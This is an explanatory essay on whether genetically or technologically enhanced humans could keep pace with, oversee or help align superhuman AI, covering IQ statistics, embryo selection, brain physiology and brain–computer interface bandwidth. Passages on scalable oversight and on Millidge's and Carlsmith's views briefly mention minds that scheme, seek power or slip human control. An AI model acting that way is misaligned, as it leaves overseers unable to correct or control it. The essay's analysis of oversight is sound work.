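# Whether enhanced humans could keep pace with and oversee superhuman AI

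## What enhancement, keeping pace and oversight mean

Human enhancement, in the debate about advanced AI, means any intervention on a person's genes, brain or neural connections that aims to raise general cognitive ability. Superhuman AI means an AI system that outperforms the best unenhanced humans at nearly all cognitive work. No AI system does this yet, and nobody has made a person dramatically more intelligent by biological means. But people are working towards both, which raises the question of whether enhanced humans could match superhuman AI, or at least supervise it.

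The question combines three tasks and needs a separate answer for each, because someone could be capable of one but not another. Keeping pace means staying competitive with AI systems as they continue to improve. Oversight means judging an AI system's work well enough, and with enough authority, to correct or stop it. The third task is to solve the alignment problem once, by finding a way to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. If researchers found a method that held for superhuman systems, they would not need to outthink those systems afterwards.

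### Three tasks, three bars

Keeping pace is the hardest of the three, because AI systems keep improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own figures for its agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. Someone enhanced as an embryo is enhanced only once, and then needs about twenty years to grow up and train. She would have to start her career ahead of whatever AI systems exist by then, and then improve as fast as they do.

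An overseer can be slower than the system she oversees, and worse at the work, as long as she can tell good work from bad. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recently asked models to design new tests of AI ability and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. They did not have to produce a better design to judge these. But the designs were below the researchers' own standard, and overseeing superhuman AI would mean judging work above it.

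The third bar is solving the alignment problem, which faster AI progress does not make harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use Einstein as their example in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It. Einstein reached general relativity by thinking hard about little evidence, long before anyone could see satellite clocks drift. They suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond him might get alignment right in the same way, without needing a disaster to correct them. Under this bridge argument, enhanced researchers need to solve alignment only once and don't have to compete with AI for ever. They would need enough time to do this, so Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development halted first.

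### The scale of intelligence

An IQ test gives a person tasks in reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed, and compares the result with those of people the same age. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, and psychologists treat what the scores have in common as general intelligence. The average score is set at 100, and one standard deviation (SD), the unit of spread, is 15 points. Because an IQ score is a rank in a population rather than an amount of thinking, someone with an IQ of 150 does not think one and a half times as well as someone with an IQ of 100.

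If intelligence follows the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the share of people more than *z* SD above average is 1 − Φ(*z*), where Φ is the curve's cumulative distribution function. That share shrinks very quickly:

| Above average | IQ | Rarity | Expected among 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | about 180 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | about 1 in 30,000 | about 250,000 |
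| +6 SD | 190 | about 1 in a billion | about 8 |
| +7 SD | 205 | about 1 in a trillion | probably nobody |

Strong enhancement means raising IQ by more than about 2.5 standard deviations (SD), or some 37 points. Raising a whole group's IQ increases the share of people with very high scores proportionally far more than it increases the average. A shift of 0.5 SD makes IQs above 160 about seven times as common in the group, and a shift of 3 SD makes them about 5,000 times as common.

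In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a writer on reproductive genetics who posts as tsvibt, aims for many people with intelligence 7 standard deviations above the mean. He thinks introducing advanced AI safely will require solving philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the few decades available. He does not aim higher because that would add unnecessary risk.

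No test is calibrated at these levels. Test makers fix their scales on samples of a few thousand people, and a sample of 2,000 would contain about three people above +3 SD and most likely nobody above +4. Scores higher than that are extrapolated from the curve rather than based on people who have taken the test. Beren Millidge (2025) notes in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* that geneticists face the same gap, since samples deep in the tail are rare or non-existent and so nobody can reliably model what genes do there. He mentions IQs in the 300s, more than 13 SD above the mean, but warns that such figures assume the effects of genes simply add together.

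Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, though good enough to select on, and he also wants more creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement. "+7 SD" is best read as "probably beyond anyone who has ever lived, on whatever IQ tests measure". That leaves open whether judgement would rise too, which may be the more important question for oversight.

### Routes to enhancement

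Embryo selection uses a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Clinics can already score IVF embryos and implant the one with the highest score. Stronger methods would edit the genome directly or repeat the selection over several generations of cells in the laboratory. According to Benson-Tilsen, existing scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least one third. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations (SD) would then raise IQ by about 3.3 SD, or 50 points. The main obstacle he sees is giving the resulting cell the chemical markings on its DNA that healthy development needs. The child would also need time to grow up.

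Delivering gene editors to the brain cells of living adults would avoid the wait for an enhanced child to grow up. But by adulthood many of the relevant genes have already had their effect and the best periods for some kinds of learning have passed, and the editors would miss many cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations.

A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from neurons, writes signals to them, or both. Implants already let some paralysed people type and move a cursor, but restoring a lost ability is far from making a healthy person think better. Benson-Tilsen has more hope for connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons may learn to use such a link without an engineer first decoding the signals.

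Whole brain emulation is the simulation of a particular human brain on a computer. Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described the procedure in an article for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and photograph the slices through microscopes. Software would use the images to map the connections between neurons, and a powerful computer would run the map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. He expected cruder versions to come first and to produce distorted, only roughly human minds.

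Emulation is a borderline case between enhanced humans and AI. An emulated person runs as software, so she could in principle be copied and sped up, unlike a biological brain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith still counts her work as enhanced human labour, because a sufficiently faithful copy would keep the original person's motives. If the process loses those motives, he counts the result as AI. An emulation might therefore keep pace where a genetically enhanced person could not, but only by giving up much of what distinguishes enhanced humans from AI.

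### Where AI stands, and why oversight has to scale

How close AI systems are to superhuman depends a good deal on the task. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Kelly Hong of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although those two lead the institute's index of AI capabilities. METR's latest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Models remain weaker at tasks that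 call for judgement than at coding, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The pace of AI progress is harder to measure than its level. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI now speeds up AI research at Anthropic. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, its central estimate is that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that AI could be driving its own improvement within a year. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that about 80% of the speed-up could come from using AI in the research. But Anthropic redacted most of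 the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

Ramez Naam disputes such forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than popular extrapolations predict, and that the gap is growing. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less, so his argument and METR's estimate mostly concern different companies and could both be right.

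AI's present weakness in judgement makes oversight easier, but that may not last. Current alignment methods rely on people, or systems trained on people's verdicts, to mark the model's behaviour as good or bad, which they cannot do if they cannot follow the work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post, argues mainly from this reliance on human supervision that aligning superhuman systems is a real and unsolved problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* similarly cautions that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman.

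Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. She cannot assess the candidates' business plans, but she might get the candidates to criticise one another until she only has to check a few simple facts. Scalable oversight tries to make her job easier in this way, whereas enhancement would be like making her older. People could do both, but how much enhancement would add once scalable oversight works is disputed.

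### Who holds what

Yudkowsky and Soares separate the tasks most sharply. They answer "No" to the question of whether enhancement would let people keep pace, and in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare the attempt to building cyborg horses in 1908 to race the Model T. They still favour enhancement as a way to help with alignment. Their page *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that smarter people might also write better treaties, and might speed up ordinary science enough to weaken the case for rushing towards superhuman AI. Bostrom made a similar distinction earlier. He thought that enhancement would lead machines to overtake humans sooner, since smarter people would also be better computer scientists, but that having more competent people oversee the transition would still be better on balance.

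Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, has argued that people should merge with machines to avoid being left behind. The forum post *We have to Upgrade* makes a related case for brain-computer interfaces and estimates that people have about six years of control left. If that estimate is right, then within about six years implants would have to do far more than help patients type.

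Benson-Tilsen calls strong enhancement "the only way forward for humanity". In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he also argues that making people less intelligent surely wouldn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. He doesn't establish by this argument how much it would help or when, and Bostrom's worry about faster computer science is a reason to think enhancement could instead increase the risk.

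Millidge thinks aligning AI is easier than aligning enhanced humans. Developers can pause an AI system, copy it, return it to an earlier state and read at least some of its reasoning, none of which they can do to a person. Enhanced people might also scheme or want power, as people do now. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic motives as everyone else. Part of this disagreement is about scale. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a small, carefully chosen group, modestly enhanced, inside a well-designed institution. Millidge is considering millions of people a year, enhanced far outside the human range, to whom society hands over its future. His objection is much weaker against the small group.

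Carlsmith treats enhanced human labour as one "waystation" among several, meaning an intermediate goal like a global pause in AI development or safe AI systems that do alignment research themselves. He trusts human motives less than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He suggests that people are tolerably safe to live with largely because no individual has a realistic option of taking over. Enhanced people with the kind of power that observers fear in advanced AI might have that option, and he does not think anyone should assume they would decline it.

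## Physical limits of the brain compared with digital hardware

Whatever their motives, enhanced people would still think with neurons, which are slow and have to fit inside a skull. Bostrom compared neurons with computer parts in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. These are his main figures, where one hertz (Hz) is one event per second:

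| | Human brain | Digital hardware | Hardware's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak rate of one element | 200 Hz | 2 GHz | 10 million times |
| Signal speed | up to 120 m/s | 300 million m/s | 2.5 million times |
| Number of elements | just under 100 billion neurons | a warehouse full, or more | no fixed ceiling |
| Working memory | four or five items | grows with the hardware | no fixed ceiling |

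### Firing rate and signal speed

At 200 Hz, the brain can perform little more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second, and Bostrom thinks perhaps only a few dozen. It compensates by carrying out an enormous number of operations at once.

Enhancement could do very little to raise the firing rate of neurons. A spike, the electrical pulse that a neuron sends, lasts about a millisecond, so even the fastest neurons fire only a few hundred times per second. Most fire far less often because spikes take energy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. He cites an estimate that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Even if enhancement doubled the peak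 rate, transistors would still be five million times faster.

Signal speed is less of a problem than the table suggests. Bostrom calculates that two parts of a brain can exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds if the brain is smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, roughly 80 times the volume of a human brain. But his calculation assumes a speed of 120 m/s, which only the fastest axons (the fibres that carry spikes) reach, and most are slower. Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more room. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* notes that axons don't seem to thicken in proportion as brains get bigger, so delays over long distances increase.

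Genetic changes could shift the balance between thick and thin axons, but not by a factor of a million. Replacing some long axons with wires or optical fibre could do more. Benson-Tilsen guesses that artificial links would be faster and more compact than axons and use a similar amount of energy, if surgeons could connect enough of them.

### Energy and heat

The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) reports that the brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but accounts for 20% of its energy use, rising to 60% in newborns. This was a serious burden when people often went hungry, but it hardly matters for people with plenty of food, so enhancement could relax this limit on energy use.

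Heat is a related concern, because the energy the brain uses becomes heat inside a well-insulated skull. Blood carries this heat away, and a larger brain would need cooler blood or faster blood flow. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites theoretical work suggesting that heat and energy supply alone would not limit the human brain until it was at least ten times its present size.

### Skull volume and wiring

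A bigger brain needs a bigger head, which has to pass through the birth canal. Caesarean sections partly remove that obstacle. More of the growth could also happen after birth. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a longer childhood was much riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is now.

A larger brain might improve cognitive ability only slightly. The correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in humans is about 0.4. Even if size caused all of it, a brain one standard deviation (SD) larger would add only 0.4 SD of cognitive ability, or 6 IQ points. Sperm whales have brains five times as large as ours but are not noticeably more intelligent.

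Wiring is the more serious constraint. If every unit in a network connects to every other, *U* units need *U*(*U* − 1) connections, so going from 10 units to 20 raises the number of connections from 90 to 380. Brains are not fully connected, but as they get larger, their white matter (the long insulated axons between distant regions) still grows faster than the grey matter that holds the cell bodies. White matter makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. Hofman's model predicts that it would make up about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre primate brain, which is roughly twice the human volume.

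In the same model, processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres. Beyond that, adding neurons reduces capacity through delays and lost connections by more than the neurons themselves add. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* supports the general pattern with brain scans from 14 primate species, in which larger brains had sparser long-range connections and longer communication paths.

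Hofman concludes that human evolution has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. That seems too strong, since he estimates that processing power would peak in a brain two to three times the present size. His estimate also assumes that a larger brain would follow the same design as the brains of living primates, none of which is larger than a human's, so it is weaker evidence about what neurons could do in a different arrangement. Enhancement could therefore relax the volume limit in principle, but nobody knows how to grow such a brain, and it would not fit in an adult's skull.

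A smaller step would be to transplant lab-grown neurons. Benson-Tilsen envisions transplanting more than 100 million, only about 0.1% of the brain's total. He suspects that long-range communication may limit problem-solving more than the number of neurons does, in which case the transplant might achieve little.

### Working memory

People can hold about four or five items in mind at once. Bostrom warns against comparing this directly with a computer's memory, but he expects machines could have much larger working memories. Such machines might grasp at once relationships that people have to work through piece by piece. Pen and paper are of limited help, because notes store the items without letting anyone think about all of them together.

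This limit doesn't follow from any of the physical figures above, so it is hard to say whether enhancement could relax it. Selecting for IQ would probably improve working memory somewhat, since IQ tests include memory tasks, but that is no reason to expect somebody who can hold fifty items in mind at once.

Long-term storage is even harder to compare. Bostrom quotes an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, whereas Hofman gives its capacity as 1.25 trillion bytes, or 10 trillion bits. The first figure is for what people have stored and the second is for what they could store, but they differ by a factor of 10,000, so neither is a good basis for an argument.

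### Clock speed and thinking speed

Bostrom's factor of ten million compares one neuron with one processor, so it doesn't mean that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* tries to estimate the difference in thinking speed. If the work of a single spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a human. As the page acknowledges, this leaves out the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. It also assumes circuits wired specially for the job, while AI systems run on more general chips that share their operations among many simulated neurons. The speed of those systems depends on how many operations the whole machine performs in a given time and how many it needs.

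Carlsmith estimates the second number in floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) per second, or FLOP/s. He starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. The simplest model uses one operation per arriving spike, and some of the experts he consulted thought 1 to 100 would be enough to cover learning. He therefore finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Bostrom's 1998 estimate was 10¹⁷, but it assumed that neurons fire about 100 spikes per second on average, which Carlsmith considers far too high.

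These figures can be used to test the claim of a 10,000-fold speed-up. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine with that capacity could think at human speed, whatever its clock rate. To think 10,000 times faster, it would need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The Frontier supercomputer, the world's fastest when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* appeared, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, so the speed-up would take about six Frontiers. It would take 6% of one Frontier at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about 600 Frontiers at the top. Very fast machine thought therefore looks physically possible, but it would require enough hardware to supply this capacity as well as fast transistors.

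Operation counts leave out software and data movement. Carlsmith stresses that his figures assume the right software, which could be very hard to create. When he wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm *C. elegans* across a wide range of situations, even though it has only 302 neurons and biologists had mapped their connections by 1986. Much of a computer's work is moving data, so the wiring problem affects chips as well as brains. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

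The brain still has a large advantage in energy efficiency. Frontier draws 21 megawatts, or about 80 billion FLOP/s per watt. A brain doing the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 50 trillion FLOP/s per watt, about 600 times as many. Over Carlsmith's whole range, the brain's advantage runs from about 6 times to 60,000 times. This comparison probably overstates the brain's advantage, because Frontier's figure is for high-precision arithmetic, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough for a synapse. Chips built for low-precision work should come closer to the brain's efficiency.

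The brain's advantage in energy efficiency matters less for keeping pace than it might seem. A machine that needed 600 times the brain's power would draw 12 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $1.20 an hour, much less than a researcher's wage.

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. By one calculation that Carlsmith reports, 20 watts could power at most about 2 × 10²² bit erasures per second, far above his estimates for the brain. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell, whose *Brain Efficiency* measures the brain against several kinds of physical limit, replies that this comparison is unfair. He argues that a synapse does something closer to multiplication than to flipping a switch, that multiplication needs far more energy,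 and that communication uses most of the power anyway. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that Cannell's analysis is flawed.

Cannell's claim that brain tissue has little efficiency left to gain is hotly disputed, but the answer makes limited difference to enhancement, because even if he is wrong, nobody knows how to redesign a neuron to make it more efficient. In either case, engineers can give a computer more power and space, but they can do little to give a brain more of either.

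### Algernon's law

If a much better brain is possible within these limits, it seems odd that evolution has not produced one. Writers on enhancement call this argument Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last. *What is Algernon's Law?* gives Yudkowsky's original wording: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage".

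Intelligence presumably helped people to survive and have children. If a simple genetic change could make them much more intelligent without a serious drawback, it would probably have arisen and spread. Since people don't have it, such a change probably has a hidden drawback. There is reason to suspect the same of any drug said to have this effect.

Bostrom and colleagues turn this into a test for particular proposals, building on Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature*. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to explain why people haven't already evolved it. There are several good explanations:

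- The enhancement may use more energy. A hungrier brain was a danger in a famine, but most people in rich countries can now afford the extra calories.
- Evolution may have penalised the trait for reasons that no longer apply, or that people don't care about. A hunter-gatherer who could shut out her surroundings for hours might not notice a predator, whereas for someone who reads papers all day it is an advantage. Many people would also accept having fewer children in exchange for greater intelligence.
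- The improvement may consist of removing rare harmful mutations. Natural selection removes these only up to a point, as Benson-Tilsen notes, and somebody choosing or editing a genome could apply much stronger selection.
- A helpful variant may simply not have had time to spread. One that raises reproductive success by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of the population to half of it, which is over 200,000 years.

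JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, offers iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples. Neither seriously challenges the law as Yudkowsky words it, because iodine corrects a deficiency and coffee does not make anyone dramatically more intelligent. Bostrom and colleagues are also wary of stimulants that reduce sleep, since sleep has functions that biologists do not understand well.

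The law applies most strongly to a single drug or gene that promises a large gain, and least to changing thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect and already exist in healthy people, because natural selection acts only weakly on each of those variants. The genetic routes make this second kind of change, so they largely avoid this objection, though they face others.

### How much the genetic routes could add

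Benson-Tilsen estimates that 10 SD of selection would add 50 IQ points, based on how strongly a polygenic score correlates with IQ. If the correlation is *r*, raising the score by *s* SD should raise IQ by *r* × *s* SD on average. The correlation is the square root of the share of variation in IQ that the score explains. He rounds that share down to a ninth, so the correlation is a third and the gain is 10 × ⅓, or about 3.3 SD (50 IQ points).

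That is an average, and the score leaves eight-ninths of the variation in IQ unexplained. If the unexplained part stayed the same, the children's IQs would still have an SD of about 14 points, so most would fall between about 120 and 180. Only about one in 20,000 would reach the 7 SD he is aiming for. To make 7 SD the average, he would need either 21 SD of selection or a score that explained about half the variation. A score that good may be possible, because he estimates that genes account for more than 70% of the variation in IQ.

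Choosing among embryos at a clinic would also fall far short of 10 SD. The best of ten embryos would on average be about 1.5 SD above its family's average, and siblings' scores are only about 70% as spread out as the population's. With the same correlation of a third, the gain would be about 5 IQ points. Reaching 10 SD would take extensive gene editing or many rounds of selection in laboratory cells.

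There is good reason to doubt that the formula holds at that distance, because geneticists have no data from anyone near 10 SD and, as Millidge warned, such figures assume that the effects of genes add together. Some effects don't add, as with the sickle-cell variant. One copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease, so a score that only counted copies would rank the wrong genome highest. If variants for intelligence interact in similar ways, the gain could level off or reverse.

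The correlation may also be too high for this purpose. Parents provide a home as well as genes, and a score can pick up some of the home's effect. Siblings share a home, so scores tend to predict differences between them less well than differences between strangers. Only the genes' direct effect would carry over to an edited embryo. If removing the home's effect halved the correlation to a sixth, 10 SD of selection would add 25 points rather than 50, too few to count as strong enhancement.

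Side effects could force people to stop earlier. Many genes affect more than one trait. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the ε4 variant of APOE, which reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing brain, but raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease later. A variant that slightly raises IQ could have a side effect that nobody notices in people who carry a few such variants, but that becomes serious in someone who carries thousands. Benson-Tilsen thinks careful selection could keep these risks acceptable, and he would select for health as well.

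Editing the brain cells of living adults would add less. His optimistic ceiling of 2 to 3 SD corresponds to 30 to 45 points, and only part of that range clears the threshold for strong enhancement. The gene editors reach too few cells too late, can damage DNA, and can't undo damage the brain has already accumulated.

Adults have the advantage that they could volunteer after proving themselves as researchers. Someone who started at +4 SD and gained 2 or 3 SD would reach +6 or +7. That estimate is optimistic, because someone at +4 SD probably already carries many of the helpful variants and would have fewer left to gain.

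### Which limits are physical

Firing rate and signal speed are physical limits for anything made of neurons. Genes and drugs might change them a little, but closing the millionfold gap with digital hardware would mean replacing the neurons. Energy supply, heat and the width of the birth canal are practical limits, and modern food and medicine have already eased the limits on energy and birth. Wiring is partly a physical limit and partly a practical one, because geometry makes connections a growing burden as any brain gets larger, but the size at which the burden outweighs the benefit depends on the brain's design. The effects of gene interactions are uncertain, and they could cap biological intelligence well below 7 SD. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, notes that nobody knows how intelligent a biological being could be.

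A person genetically enhanced to +7 SD in intelligence might need fewer steps to solve a problem, or solve one that nobody else could, but each step would take her about as long as it takes anyone. If a machine could do the same thinking, its owners could speed it up by buying more hardware.

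## Connecting brains to computers

Even if nobody can speed up neurons much, people might still be able to use a computer's speed by connecting to one. They already connect to computers through keyboards and screens. Elon Musk argues that these are too slow, and that implants could make the connection fast enough for people to keep up with AI.

### The case for merging

Musk compares people and machines in bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At the World Government Summit in Dubai, he put AI at a trillion bits per second and people at 10, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk*. He said a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep a much smarter machine under human direction, and the usefulness problem is presumably that people would have nothing left to contribute.

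Musk gave a fuller version in a 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said that for a computer, waiting for a person's words is "like talking to a tree". An AI system might struggle to make people happy because they communicate so little, just as a person would struggle to make a tree happy. Musk thought implants could let people send information a thousand to a million times faster, perhaps reaching a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. He said this would "better align collective human will with AI", though he didn't claim it was certain.

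His argument works only if communication is what holds people back. It also assumes that a connected person would still have something to contribute.

### What an implant does

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. His implant turns attempted speech into text in four steps:

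1. Four arrays of 64 electrodes each, which surgeons placed in the part of his brain that controls speech, pick up the activity of nearby neurons.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting.
3. A language model turns these estimates into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.
4. The words appear on a screen, where he can correct them, and a synthetic copy of his former voice can read them out.

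Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. When researchers gave him sentences to repeat, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. He also moves a cursor by imagining hand movements, at 2.9 bits per second. An ordinary mouse reached about 5 bits per second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, but the two tests may not be directly comparable.

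Recent progress has been more in accuracy and everyday use than in speed. Two speech implants had already reached 62 and 78 words per minute in 2023, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, though the faster one had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. Users may also no longer need to attempt the movements of speech. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied people who only imagined saying words, and Zimmer (2025) reports that the computer often identified those words correctly.

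All of this evidence comes from very few patients. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review of the field, found 15 studies of implants inside the cortex, covering 29 cases. None of the patients had working use of their arms and legs.

Sending information into the brain is much less developed. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that touch signals delivered through electrodes in the brain have improved people's control of a robotic arm. Restoring vision has proved harder. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, report that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient remained legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. Neuralink plans to bypass the eye by stimulating the visual cortex, though Musk expects the picture to be low-resolution at first.

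### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that deliberate human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so it matters which key a typist presses but not how hard. English is predictable enough that each letter carries only about one bit on average. An expert typist at 120 words per minute therefore produces:

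2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

The same conversion, five bits per word, puts implants and ordinary methods on one scale:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Speech implant at home (2026) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, small vocabulary (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
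| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

The man with the speech implant communicates slightly faster than average typists, whose speed was measured in a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers (cited in Zimmer, 2024). This is an enormous gain for him, but someone who can already type or talk would gain nothing from the implant.

Musk would reply that an implant would bypass slow fingers and mouths. Zheng and Meister therefore looked at tasks in which people take in information without having to move fast. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded looked at his cube for 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. Identifying one of all the possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Meister concludes in The Transmitter's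 *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that neither the fingers nor the voice is a tight bottleneck.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead. Speaking in Dubai, Musk gave the same figure for people in general, but he and the two neuroscientists disagree about whether the body or thinking sets the limit.

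### Criticisms of the figure

Ten bits per second is a rough middle value. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. Even at 50, a person would use only 1/20,000 of the capacity of a one-megabit-per-second link.

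Another objection is that the estimate leaves out everything people do without thinking. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer that including the signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Those signals would help someone control a robotic body, but they wouldn't convey that person's opinion of an AI system's research. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight". In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant company Paradromics, Angle likewise puts perception and behaviour below 50 bits per second across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

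According to *SONIC*, Paradromics' own device has carried over 200 bits per second, which is more than speech conveys. In that experiment, researchers played rapid tones to sheep and identified the tones from activity in their auditory cortex. This tests the hardware well, but the sheep weren't choosing what to communicate. A person has to select what she means and confirm it, and Jiang expects this to become the main limit as implants improve. A decoder that also transmitted the words she had considered and rejected would be faster, but it would convey her opinion less accurately.

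Jiang accepts that people might still form thoughts faster than they can express them, because all existing measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. But he doubts the difference is enormous. Brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brain volumes differ several thousandfold, which suggests to him that the brain's timing is matched to that of muscles. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit on conscious thought.

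For difficult work, output speed seems even less important. Choosing one of 32 legal moves in chess conveys five bits, so a player who thinks for ten minutes before moving produces less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A faster way to output the move would save her very little time. Similarly, an overseer who spends a day checking a proof and then approves or rejects it conveys a single bit.

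### Loading knowledge and skills

A fast link into the brain might matter more than a fast link out, if it could deliver understanding as well as data. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that screens already deliver data quickly, and that the visual cortex is good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into what the person already believes and can do. Scientists would need to know the "data format" in which brains store beliefs and experience, and they are far from knowing it.

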